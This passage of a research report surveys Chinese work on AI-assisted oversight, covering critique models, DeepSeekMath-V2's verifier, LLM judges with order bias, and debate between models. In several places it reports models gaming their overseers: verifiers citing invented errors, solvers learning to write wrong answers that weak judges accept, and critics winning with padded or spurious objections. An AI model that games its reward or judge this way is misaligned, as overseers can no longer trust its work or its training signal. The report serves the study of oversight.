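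On this test, five of the six models did worse after critiquing their own answers, losing between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average. Only OpenAI's o1-mini improved, by 3.3 points, and its initial scores were unusually low on a couple of the datasets. Four of the six also scored lower when correcting someone else's solution than when answering the questions from scratch. This is some evidence against the idea that checking is easier than producing, at least for models of early 2025. Still, the test has no human judges and measures something slightly different from what an overseer needs. A hint that lets a strong model fix its own proof could be useless to a person deciding whether the proof is valid.

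### DeepSeek's check on its own verifier

DeepSeek has taken critique of critique further in practice than Wen and colleagues did, and for a different purpose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) aimed for a model that writes rigorous proofs in ordinary mathematical language. An answer key can't check such proofs, because a proof has no final number to compare and a correct number can come from bad reasoning. So they needed a verifier to read and score each proof.

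Mathematical experts scored a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The team then trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and score it, rewarding it more the closer its score came to the expert's. The verifier could earn the full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if the error it cited wasn't there. *RealCritic* had found the same weakness in CriticBench.

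To close this loophole, experts also scored the verifier's analyses. The team used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the verifier's score. The verifier's reward became its accuracy score multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so an analysis with the right score but an invented error now earns 1 × 0 = 0.

The meta-verifier's average quality mark for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier was trained to get high marks from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Marks from the experts on the same analyses, from before and after training, would be better evidence.

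The verifier then supplied the reward for training the generator, the model that writes the proofs. The generator has to follow each proof with its own assessment. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator gets nothing for rating it perfect, but gets 0.24 for rating it 0 and correctly explaining what went wrong. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The generator therefore gets some reward for admitting failure and much more for finding the mistake and fixing it.

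As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and labelling new proofs by hand took longer. DeepSeek automated that too:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and the majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported problem survives the checks, it gets a 1. The pipeline discards the unclear cases or sends them to experts.

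This pipeline completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. They trust it on the grounds that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, which is the hypothesis that Wen and colleagues tested on their annotators. That hypothesis is very plausible for maths proofs. But if the verifier misses a proof's flaws on every attempt, the proof goes into the training data as an example of a perfect one. More attempts help only with errors that the verifier sometimes catches.

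With a lot of computing time, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked those proofs, so the verifier can't have been badly wrong across the board. But the same model now writes and checks the proofs, and each new generator starts as a copy of the verifier, so this isn't a case of a weaker model overseeing a stronger one. Shao and colleagues present the work as a way to build more capable mathematical AI, not as safety research.

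### Weaker critics, stronger models

Other verifiers are not as good at this as DeepSeek's results might suggest. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, tested current models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that experts had already checked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best overall, accepting 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejecting 70.6% of the invalid ones, but only 55.8% when it also had to give sound reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. The team deliberately chose proofs on which a verifier kept changing its verdict, so these cases are harder than usual, but they are also the ones where a person would most want help.

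The same project provides the best Chinese evidence that a weaker model can check a stronger one. The team started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which could prove 27% of the undergraduate problems, compared with 64.5% for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. They trained it on roughly 2,000 proofs with expert comments and about 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for analyses that matched the experts'. The trained model read each proof eight times and passed it only if it approved the proof every time. On proofs it hadn't seen, its verdicts scored 82.1 out of 100, well ahead of GPT-5.5's.

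With the right training, a model that is worse at proving things can still be better at judging proofs. Two details limit how far this generalizes. The training proofs were attempts at the benchmark's own problems, and the test held back proofs but not necessarily problems, so the verifier may have learned the typical mistakes on those particular questions. The training also relied on experts who could say which proofs were valid, and overseers of a superhuman mathematician wouldn't have expert judgement at that level.

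In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) at Rutgers University in the United States have the weak model suggest what might need another look in an answer, such as a missing condition, rather than judge the answer. A 3.8-billion-parameter critic raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, and by 1.5 points on a set of difficult science questions. Much of the gain on the instructions test may have come from the second attempt rather than the critique, since the stronger model still improved to 68.3% when the researchers deliberately gave it a critique that had done harm elsewhere. For training, they kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so they needed to know the correct answers, as the Fudan group did.

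Few of these studies put the critiques in front of people, and the limited evidence gives some reason for caution. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a machine-learning paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four converge on a fair score, or it may have steered them all through the issues it raised and how it presented them. The trial is too small to tell which, but possible steering matters for any scheme that relies on voting, because people who have all read the same critique are no longer independent voters.

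*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for critics, who must support every claim of an error with a "witness" that a checker can confirm in limited time. A witness can be a counterexample, a test that the program fails, or two statements in the answer that contradict each other. For the million-line program, it might be an input that a reviewer can run to see the program leak a password. A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check in the time available, so a model gains less by burying a flaw in a long argument. Requiring witnesses would prevent critics from inventing errors more effectively than anything in the Chinese studies, but it can't make a critic report an error that it has missed or would prefer not to mention.

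## Does AI-assisted evaluation in China count as oversight?

A critique model explains what is wrong with an answer, while an LLM judge scores or ranks answers and may explain why. Developers use judges' verdicts in place of people's to compare and train models. Chinese groups have built judges since 2023. These judges save human time, so they count as oversight if the goal is to reduce the human work of evaluation. They count for less if the goal is to supervise models whose answers people can't evaluate, because researchers have mostly tested the judges on answers that people can.

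### Building a judge

Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question about how many albums a band would have released if it had added two to its existing two. One answer is "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". Word-overlap measures gave "4" a score of zero, because the reference answer spelled the number out, and gave the fragment between 0.24 and 0.52 out of 1. The judge that Zhu and colleagues trained gave "4" a score of 10 and the fragment a score of 1.

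The quickest way to get an AI judge is to prompt a strong general model. Researchers give it the question and the answers, list the criteria (typically helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail) and ask for scores from 1 to 10. The judge can grade one answer at a time (pointwise grading) or compare two (pairwise comparison). Training usually needs a score for each answer. Comparing two answers is often easier, but it can't show whether either one is good.

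In 2023 the strong model was usually GPT-4. It was expensive to use at scale and required sending data to OpenAI, which could change the model at any time, making results hard to reproduce. Three Chinese groups trained open replacements that year, all with GPT-4 as the main teacher.

Zhu and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built JudgeLM by fine-tuning models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers from 11 open models. Collecting the verdicts cost about $4,000.

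*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners. The researchers sorted requests into 58 types, such as email writing and planning, and wrote 332 criteria for GPT-4 to apply. For comparisons between two responses, they kept GPT-4's verdict only if it matched a preference people had already recorded. That left 3,436 comparisons, a much smaller dataset than JudgeLM's, but people had in effect checked it.

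*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, addressed the vagueness of critiques written without a reference answer. GPT-4 first graded answers against a good reference, which made its comments more specific, and then rewrote the comments to remove direct comparisons with the reference. The judge trained on these comments could in principle be specific without a reference. GPT-4 also wrote the references, though people checked them and corrected them where necessary.

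### What agreement with people measures

JudgeLM's headline result is about 90% agreement with GPT-4, its teacher. Zhu and colleagues compare this favourably with the 82% agreement between people on a different benchmark. But on a separate test labelled by people, the largest JudgeLM matched the human labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, so the student was a better judge than its teacher on that test.

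Auto-J agreed with people 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4 and 42.7% for ChatGPT. These figures look worse than JudgeLM's partly because Li and colleagues scored more strictly. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times and matched the human label.

Agreement also depends on whether the judge is assessing models or single answers. Ke and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores for eight models. The correlation for individual answers was 0.63 when GPT-4 had a reference answer and 0.52 when it didn't, but the correlation for models' average scores was above 0.99 either way. Errors on single answers largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, so a mediocre judge can rank models almost perfectly. Such errors matter more in training, because the reward attaches to single answers and, as Burns and colleagues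 pointed out about weak supervisors, errors that depend on the particular example don't cancel.

An AI judge can also give a fair score for bad reasons. Li and colleagues present Auto-J's comments on a recipe for grilled salmon as a success. Auto-J criticized the recipe for lacking specific cooking times and not explaining in detail how to tell when the fish was done, but the recipe said to cook the first side for 5 to 7 minutes, until the fish "flakes easily with a fork". Auto-J's score of 5 out of 10 may be about right, but its reasons would mislead anyone who relied on them. Even so, when graduate students compared critiques, they preferred Auto-J's to GPT-4's by 46% to 36%, with the rest ties.

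### The order effect

Research at Peking University revealed the best-known fault in LLM judges, that their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to compare answers to 80 questions, then swapped the order and asked again. The prompt told the judges to ignore the order.

With GPT-4 as judge, the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of 80 questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 questions (46.3%). With ChatGPT as judge, the bias was much larger and favoured the second answer. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, and the verdict changed on 66 questions.

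The effect was larger when the answers were closer in quality. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, it changed its verdict on only 4 questions. This is a problem for training, because a judge often has to choose between several answers from the same model, and these tend to be similar in quality.

Wang and colleagues proposed three corrections:

1. The judge writes its reasons before its scores, and does so three times. A language model writes in order, so reasons that come after a score can't influence it.
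2. The judge sees the answers in both orders, and the scores are averaged.
3. People take over the 20% of questions on which the six resulting verdicts vary most. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of verdicts that are wins, ties or losses. Six identical verdicts give 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each outcome give the maximum, 1.10.

The answer key was the majority vote of three of the researchers. GPT-4 matched it on 52.7% of questions at first, 62.5% after the first two corrections and 73.8% after all three. The individual researchers averaged 71.7%, which is probably too high because each also had a vote in the key.

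In the last step, the people who took over the 16 hard questions used the same majority vote that served as the answer key, so the score on those questions was perfect by construction. The rise from 62.5% to 73.8% means that GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of them. Sixteen questions chosen at random would have included about six errors, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. But GPT-4 also made 21 errors on the 64 questions where it was more consistent, and a person who checks only its inconsistent answers would miss these.

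Developers of trained judges mostly dealt with the effect of answer order by showing each training example in both orders. In a small JudgeLM experiment, this increased the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped, from 73.5% to 78.9%. The largest finished JudgeLM model reached 91.4%, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. A JudgeLM judge trained without reference answers did slightly worse with one than without one, until the researchers mixed examples with and without references in training.

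The order effect has shrunk in newer models but hasn't gone away. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-R1's rankings stayed largely the same when the order was swapped, with agreement of 0.70 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, well within what chance would produce.

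### From imitating GPT-4 to general reward models

By 2025 the more ambitious Chinese work had moved from copying GPT-4's verdicts to training judges by reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua, presents a judge for any kind of request, including ones with no answer key. The judge receives the answers in shuffled order each time it runs. One of the paper's two lead researchers is Peiyi Wang, who led the Peking study of the order effect.

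The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 2. For each request, it writes its own principles for judging the answers, then critiques each answer, then scores each from 1 to 10. In training, it receives a reward of +1 if it gives its highest score to the answer labelled best in the data, and −1 otherwise. The data combines human and AI preferences with maths solutions that the team checked against an answer key.

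The judge writes different principles each time it runs, so each run can judge differently. The team ran it up to 32 times and added up the scores. They also trained a second model, which they call a meta reward model, to recognise runs that had reached the right verdict, and used only the half of the runs that it rated highest. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 69.9% for one run, 71.0% for 32 runs and 72.8% with the meta reward model, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. On one of the benchmarks, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter judge matched a single run of a 671-billion-parameter version, although the larger version had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage.

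Results on questions with known answers are much less impressive. In one set of tests, the judge sees two answers and has to pick the correct one, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of question | One run | 32 runs with meta reward model | One run with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 68.8 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 55.6 | 56.9 | 99.8 |
| Short programs | 50.1 | 50.8 | 86.6 |
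| Average, including two other types | 59.8 | 63.2 | 91.6 |

Without a reference answer, the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, was no better than chance at telling working short programs from broken ones, which suggests it would also struggle with a million-line program. Running it 32 times hardly helped, presumably because it lacked knowledge that more attempts couldn't supply. A reward model built on the same base model but trained to give only a score averaged 66.7%, although it did much worse than DeepSeek-GRM on some other benchmarks.

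These results come from a judge built on a 2024 model, and current models are much stronger. But even the best model accepted many invalid proofs in Shanghai AI Laboratory's proof-checking tests, which suggests that the problem has moved to harder questions.

### Three tests for oversight

A judge is evidence of scalable oversight in the stricter sense, the one about ability, to the extent that it passes three tests.

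The AI judge is usually stronger than the model it judges. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, notes that developers typically use larger, more powerful models to judge smaller ones. Auto-J is a partial exception, since some of its test answers came from GPT-4 and Claude 2. A weaker judge is plausible only if judging is easier than answering, but *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites evidence that models are sometimes better at producing answers than at evaluating them.

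One test of whether AI-assisted evaluation counts as oversight is whether its accuracy is measured on questions people can't judge unaided. Answer keys and expert verdicts on hard questions meet this standard, at least for people who aren't experts, but agreement with ordinary raters doesn't. DeepSeek-GRM's science and programming results are therefore more informative about oversight than its better overall average.

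A judge that is right about 90% of ordinary answers might still fail when a model is trained to win its approval, because training searches for whatever scores well, including answers the judge gets wrong. Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. They had small models write 8, 16 or 32 answers to each question, let a judge pick the best, and asked GPT-4 to grade the choice out of 10. When an older reward model called SteamSHP chose among answers from a Llama 2 model, the average grade fell from 8.02 with 8 candidates to 7.84 with 32, because the larger pool gave the flawed judge more chances to pick a bad answer that it scored highly. With Auto-J as the judge, the average rose from 8.21 to 8.34. But Auto-J had learned from GPT-4, so the two may make the same mistakes, and picking from 32 answers is a much weaker test than thousands of steps of training.

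The table applies the tests to the four general judges and, for comparison, to the two proof verifiers described earlier.

| Judge | Year | Weaker than the judged model? | Tested where people can't judge unaided? | Tested against a model trained to please it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 2023 | Mostly not; it judged other open models | No | No |
| CritiqueLLM | 2023 | Sometimes; it also gave feedback to ChatGPT | No | No |
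| Auto-J | 2024 | Sometimes | No | Only by choosing among 32 answers |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 2025 | Not tested directly | Partly; weak results on science and code | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier | 2025 | No; the same model writes and checks proofs | Partly; experts marked the proofs | Yes, in maths |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's verifier | 2026 | Yes, compared with GPT-5.5 | Partly; experts marked the proofs | No |

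No judge passes all three. The two that come closest check mathematical proofs, where experts can eventually settle who is right. Liu and colleagues did not train a model against their general judge. They left that to future work, partly because a judge that writes out its reasoning is slow to use in large training runs.

Chinese developers work on the wider problem of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce it in AI agents. But agents can also cheat ordinary software tests, so such work may not involve an AI judge.

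### Is this the working form of oversight?

One view is that LLM judges are scalable oversight in practice. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as having too little time to check everything. LLM judges address that problem because they are fast. The smallest JudgeLM could compare 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight graphics processors. Wang and colleagues' third correction also resembles the 2016 proposal to spend human attention on a small share of cases.

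Chinese researchers also describe this work as oversight. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of AI critics by Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners, calls the ability to critique crucial for scalable oversight. Liu and colleagues say that methods like theirs should "scale human oversight more efficiently and effectively", and that people should stay in the loop.

The opposing view is that an AI judge's agreement with people shows nothing about how well it handles cases that people can't judge. Scoring by agreement can even penalise a judge for noticing what people miss. If every reviewer misses a security hole, a judge that finds it scores lower than one that doesn't. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* observes that human evaluation is nonetheless the gold standard for testing judges.

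Agreement with people is still a useful minimum, because a judge that can't match them on easy cases is unlikely to be reliable on hard ones. But it doesn't guarantee much, since DeepSeek-GRM was competitive with GPT-4o overall and was still guessing on short programs. Under the ability definition, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the general judges, and the case for counting Chinese evaluation work as oversight rests mainly on the proof verifiers.

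A version of sandwiching could properly test the general judges. Researchers would train a strong model against a weaker judge on medical or legal questions, for example, and have experts who took no part in the training mark its answers at intervals. If the judge's scores kept rising while the experts' marks stalled or fell, the model would be learning to exploit the judge's errors. DeepSeek already has most of what it would need to run this test, except the experts' time.

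## How much Chinese work is there on debate and amplification?

At least two teams in mainland China have tested whether debate between strong models helps a weaker model supervise them. Both used small Qwen models as supervisors, but their results conflict. Better-known Chinese papers on "multi-agent debate" have a different aim, and counting them as oversight would greatly overstate the amount of Chinese work. Amplification and recursive reward modelling have only loose Chinese analogues, but they also seem to get little experimental attention elsewhere.

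### One question, two kinds of debate

A small circle that rolls, without slipping, around the outside of a circle with three times its radius makes four full turns before it is back where it started. The large circumference is three times the small one, which suggests three turns, but the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small radius.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) illustrate their method with this puzzle in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. One copy of a language model answers three, as the model tends to do. A second copy, instructed to disagree, objects that the small circle also makes one trip around the large one, and answers four. A third copy, acting as judge, chooses four.

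Judged debate addresses a different problem: a person has to decide which answer to reward but can't work out which is right, though both debaters may know. Suppose one debater argues that the answer is three and the other that it is four. The second debater has to find something the person can check, such as rolling one coin around another of the same size. The reasoning that leads to three implies that the coin will turn once, but it turns twice. The debate has worked if people pick the right answer more often than they would without it, even if neither debater learns anything.

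Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the same distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They study judged debate and cite the paper by Liang and colleagues as an example of the other kind, which aims to improve a system's factual accuracy or reasoning.

### What the multi-agent papers measured

Language models often stick to a wrong answer when asked to reconsider it. Liang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, tried to fix this with debate. They collected 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of them right on its own, 27.5% when it reflected on its answers, 29.5% when it took the most common answer from several attempts, and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 got 51.0% without any of these methods.

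One of their side experiments does resemble oversight. The researchers had models debate how to translate ambiguous Chinese sentences, and varied which models debated and judged. When GPT-3.5 debated and the weaker Vicuna-13B judged, human raters gave the translations 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.69 when GPT-3.5 did both. When Vicuna debated and GPT-3.5 judged, the score was 3.25. A weak judge therefore lowered the score less than weak debaters did, but that may only be because most of the proposed translations were decent, so the judge's choice made little difference.

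The team also found that when two different models debated, the judge tended to favour the debater that shared its underlying model. This bias would matter a good deal in real oversight, where the judge might be an older model from the same family as one of the debaters.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to oversight because its models evaluate other models' answers. The Tsinghua team, with partners at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Peking University, gave several copies of ChatGPT or GPT-4 different personas. The copies read a question and two answers, discussed them for two rounds and then voted. No copy had to defend a side, and there was no separate judge.

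They tested this on the same 80 questions that Wang and colleagues had used to expose the order effect. Two discussing copies of ChatGPT matched the human verdict on 60.0% of questions, compared with 53.8% for one copy, a gain of five questions. For GPT-4 the figures were 63.8% and 61.3%, a gain of two. With each model, discussion matched the human verdict on only one more question than the corrections Wang and colleagues had proposed. Most of the benefit depended on giving the copies different personas, since copies with identical instructions did little better than a single copy.

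*ChatEval* belongs with the work on LLM judges, and as in most of that work, its referees were about as strong as the models they judged or stronger. The paper by Liang and colleagues is about getting better answers. Counting both papers would double the number of Chinese papers on debate as oversight, but the translation experiment is the only relevant result they would add.

### Two Chinese tests with a weaker supervisor

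In 2024, Sang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University tried two ways of strengthening a weak supervisor before it labelled data for a strong student. The supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, classified answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. Its assistants were untuned copies of Qwen-7B, the model also used as the student.

In the debate version, one copy argued that the answer was right and another that it was wrong. Each then rewrote its explanation twice after reading its opponent's, and the supervisor read only the latest versions. In the other version, a single assistant wrote background knowledge relevant to the question without taking a side. The table gives the percentage of correct labels or answers.

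| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's labels | Student trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background knowledge, combining 11 runs | 76.8 | 85.1 |

Debate made the supervisor slightly worse. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". The supervisor rejected this answer when it saw only the question and answer, but accepted it after reading the two explanations.

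Sang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the untuned debaters followed instructions poorly and that a long exchange confused such a small supervisor. Their suggestion that debate may not suit questions with objective answers is much less convincing, because Irving and colleagues designed debate around such questions and their theoretical results are about them.

The success of the background notes also depends on the assistant being honest. A model could slant the notes to get the supervisor to accept a wrong answer, and nobody in that set-up has a reason to object. Debate is designed for that case, so the experiment compares a method for untrustworthy assistants with one for trustworthy assistants, and it tests both on assistants that had no reason to deceive.

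A year later, Lang, Huang and Li (2025), a team at Alibaba, reported better results in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used Qwen-14B for the debaters and the student, and Qwen-7B for the supervisor. Each debate had three turns: an argument for one answer, an attack on it, and a reply. Unlike Sang and colleagues, who had only prompted their supervisor, they trained theirs on correct labels, with the debate attached to each question, so it could learn how to use debates.

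The full method used four supervisors, each trained on a different set of debates on the same questions. The student trained on the average of their predictions. The table shows percentage accuracy on yes/no versions of four datasets. Anthropic HH is the HH-RLHF preference data.

| Task | Unaided supervisor | Student, no debate | Student, one supervisor with debates | Student, four supervisors with debates | Ceiling |
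|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Anthropic HH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Lang and colleagues report that the full method recovered 57% to 77% of the performance gap, compared with 30% to 51% for plain fine-tuning. The gaps are only 2 to 4 points wide, so these are small improvements. On Anthropic HH, even the model trained on correct labels did no better than guessing, which would score about 50% on a yes/no task. The method's 70% recovery there is meaningless because both models that define the gap were guessing.

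In the same table, debate did little by itself. With one supervisor, it raised the student's accuracy by 0.2 points on three tasks and not at all on the fourth. Most of the improvement came from using four supervisors that had read different debates. Four supervisors that had read the same debates barely beat one, so the variety seems to matter. But any four texts by a strong model could provide variety. The obvious control would be to give each of the four supervisors a different set of background notes, which is close to what had worked in Beijing.

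Lang and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Students did better with debate on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points excluding the meaningless preference task. It is unclear whether the consultancy runs also used four supervisors. If they used one, the fair comparison is with the single-supervisor results, and debate's lead shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.4 points. The paper also doesn't report the supervisors' accuracy with debate, which would be the most direct test of whether debate helped them.

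Lang and colleagues give a little discouraging example of a debate, about what people use to lift scrap iron. The proposed answer, electromagnets, is correct, but the opponent claims that they are too weak for heavy loads. In the final turn, the honest debater just repeats that electromagnets lift magnetic materials and calls the opponent's argument flawed. Lang and colleagues present this as a convincing refutation, but a judge who didn't already know the answer would have no new reason to believe it. Accuracy also fell steadily when debates continued past the third turn.

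AAAI, a major AI conference, published the paper in April 2025. It claims to be the first to show that combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong training improves alignment on OpenAI's tasks. It doesn't cite Sang and colleagues, who had tried the same combination on one of those tasks a year earlier. The Alibaba team hasn't built on the result so far, since its 2026 method for selective weak-to-strong training doesn't use debate. Peking University's *Debate with Images*, which extends debate to models that handle pictures, may be a third Chinese test, depending on whether its judge is weaker than its debaters.

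### How debate has fared elsewhere

Researchers outside China have tested judged debate much more, and their results are mixed enough that the Beijing failure doesn't look unusual.

The best results involve human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues, a team based mainly in Argentina, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges weren't experts, and the researchers arranged for roughly half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

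This result supports debate, but less strongly than it first appears. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and the percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was only moderately better than chance, and with groups this small, its nine-point lead over consultancy could be random variation. Pooling several judges' verdicts and giving confident judges more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

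Other studies with human judges had similar results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that in a study by its alumni, debate raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88% and weaker models' from 48% to 76%. The debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, so some of the gain came from passing on quotations. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which used LLM judges, found that debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked information, but had mixed results otherwise.

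#### Why weak model judges often fail

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, improved significantly. Google's Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and an equally strong critic says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

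| Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, within chance |

Most of the gain came from judges no longer approving wrong answers. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a rule. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths and found a benefit in five of eight pairings, but again not in the weakest ones.

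This fits the Chinese results reasonably well. A judge with 1.8 billion parameters, reading arguments from untuned debaters, would probably meet neither condition. The Alibaba supervisor was larger and was trained to use the debates.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that holds up, Chinese groups have already built more of the parts needed for debate than their papers' titles suggest. Fudan's critic models and DeepSeek's proof verifier look for faults in a strong model's work, but those projects lack a weaker judge who reads the critique and a critic rewarded for persuading the judge.

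#### Debate as a training method

All these experiments test debate on models that are already trained. A harder test would be to train a model to win the judge's approval, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier as the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the test at Google DeepMind with a judge that was weaker than the model in training. The task was competition-style maths, and the researchers kept the correct answers out of training so they could use them to measure cheating. The steps were:

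1. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argues against the solution.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed 2.1 points of that 4.7-point gap, or 45%. The PGRs in Chinese weak-to-strong studies measure the gap from the weak supervisor instead of from a student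 trained without debate, so they aren't comparable with this figure.

The two-point difference is small, and the stability matters more. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy collapses after the peak is dangerous to use.

The debate worked only after the researchers stopped the critic from cheating too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but cut off arguments that needed more space. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They also cite another group's study, which trained a Qwen model in a similar way. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

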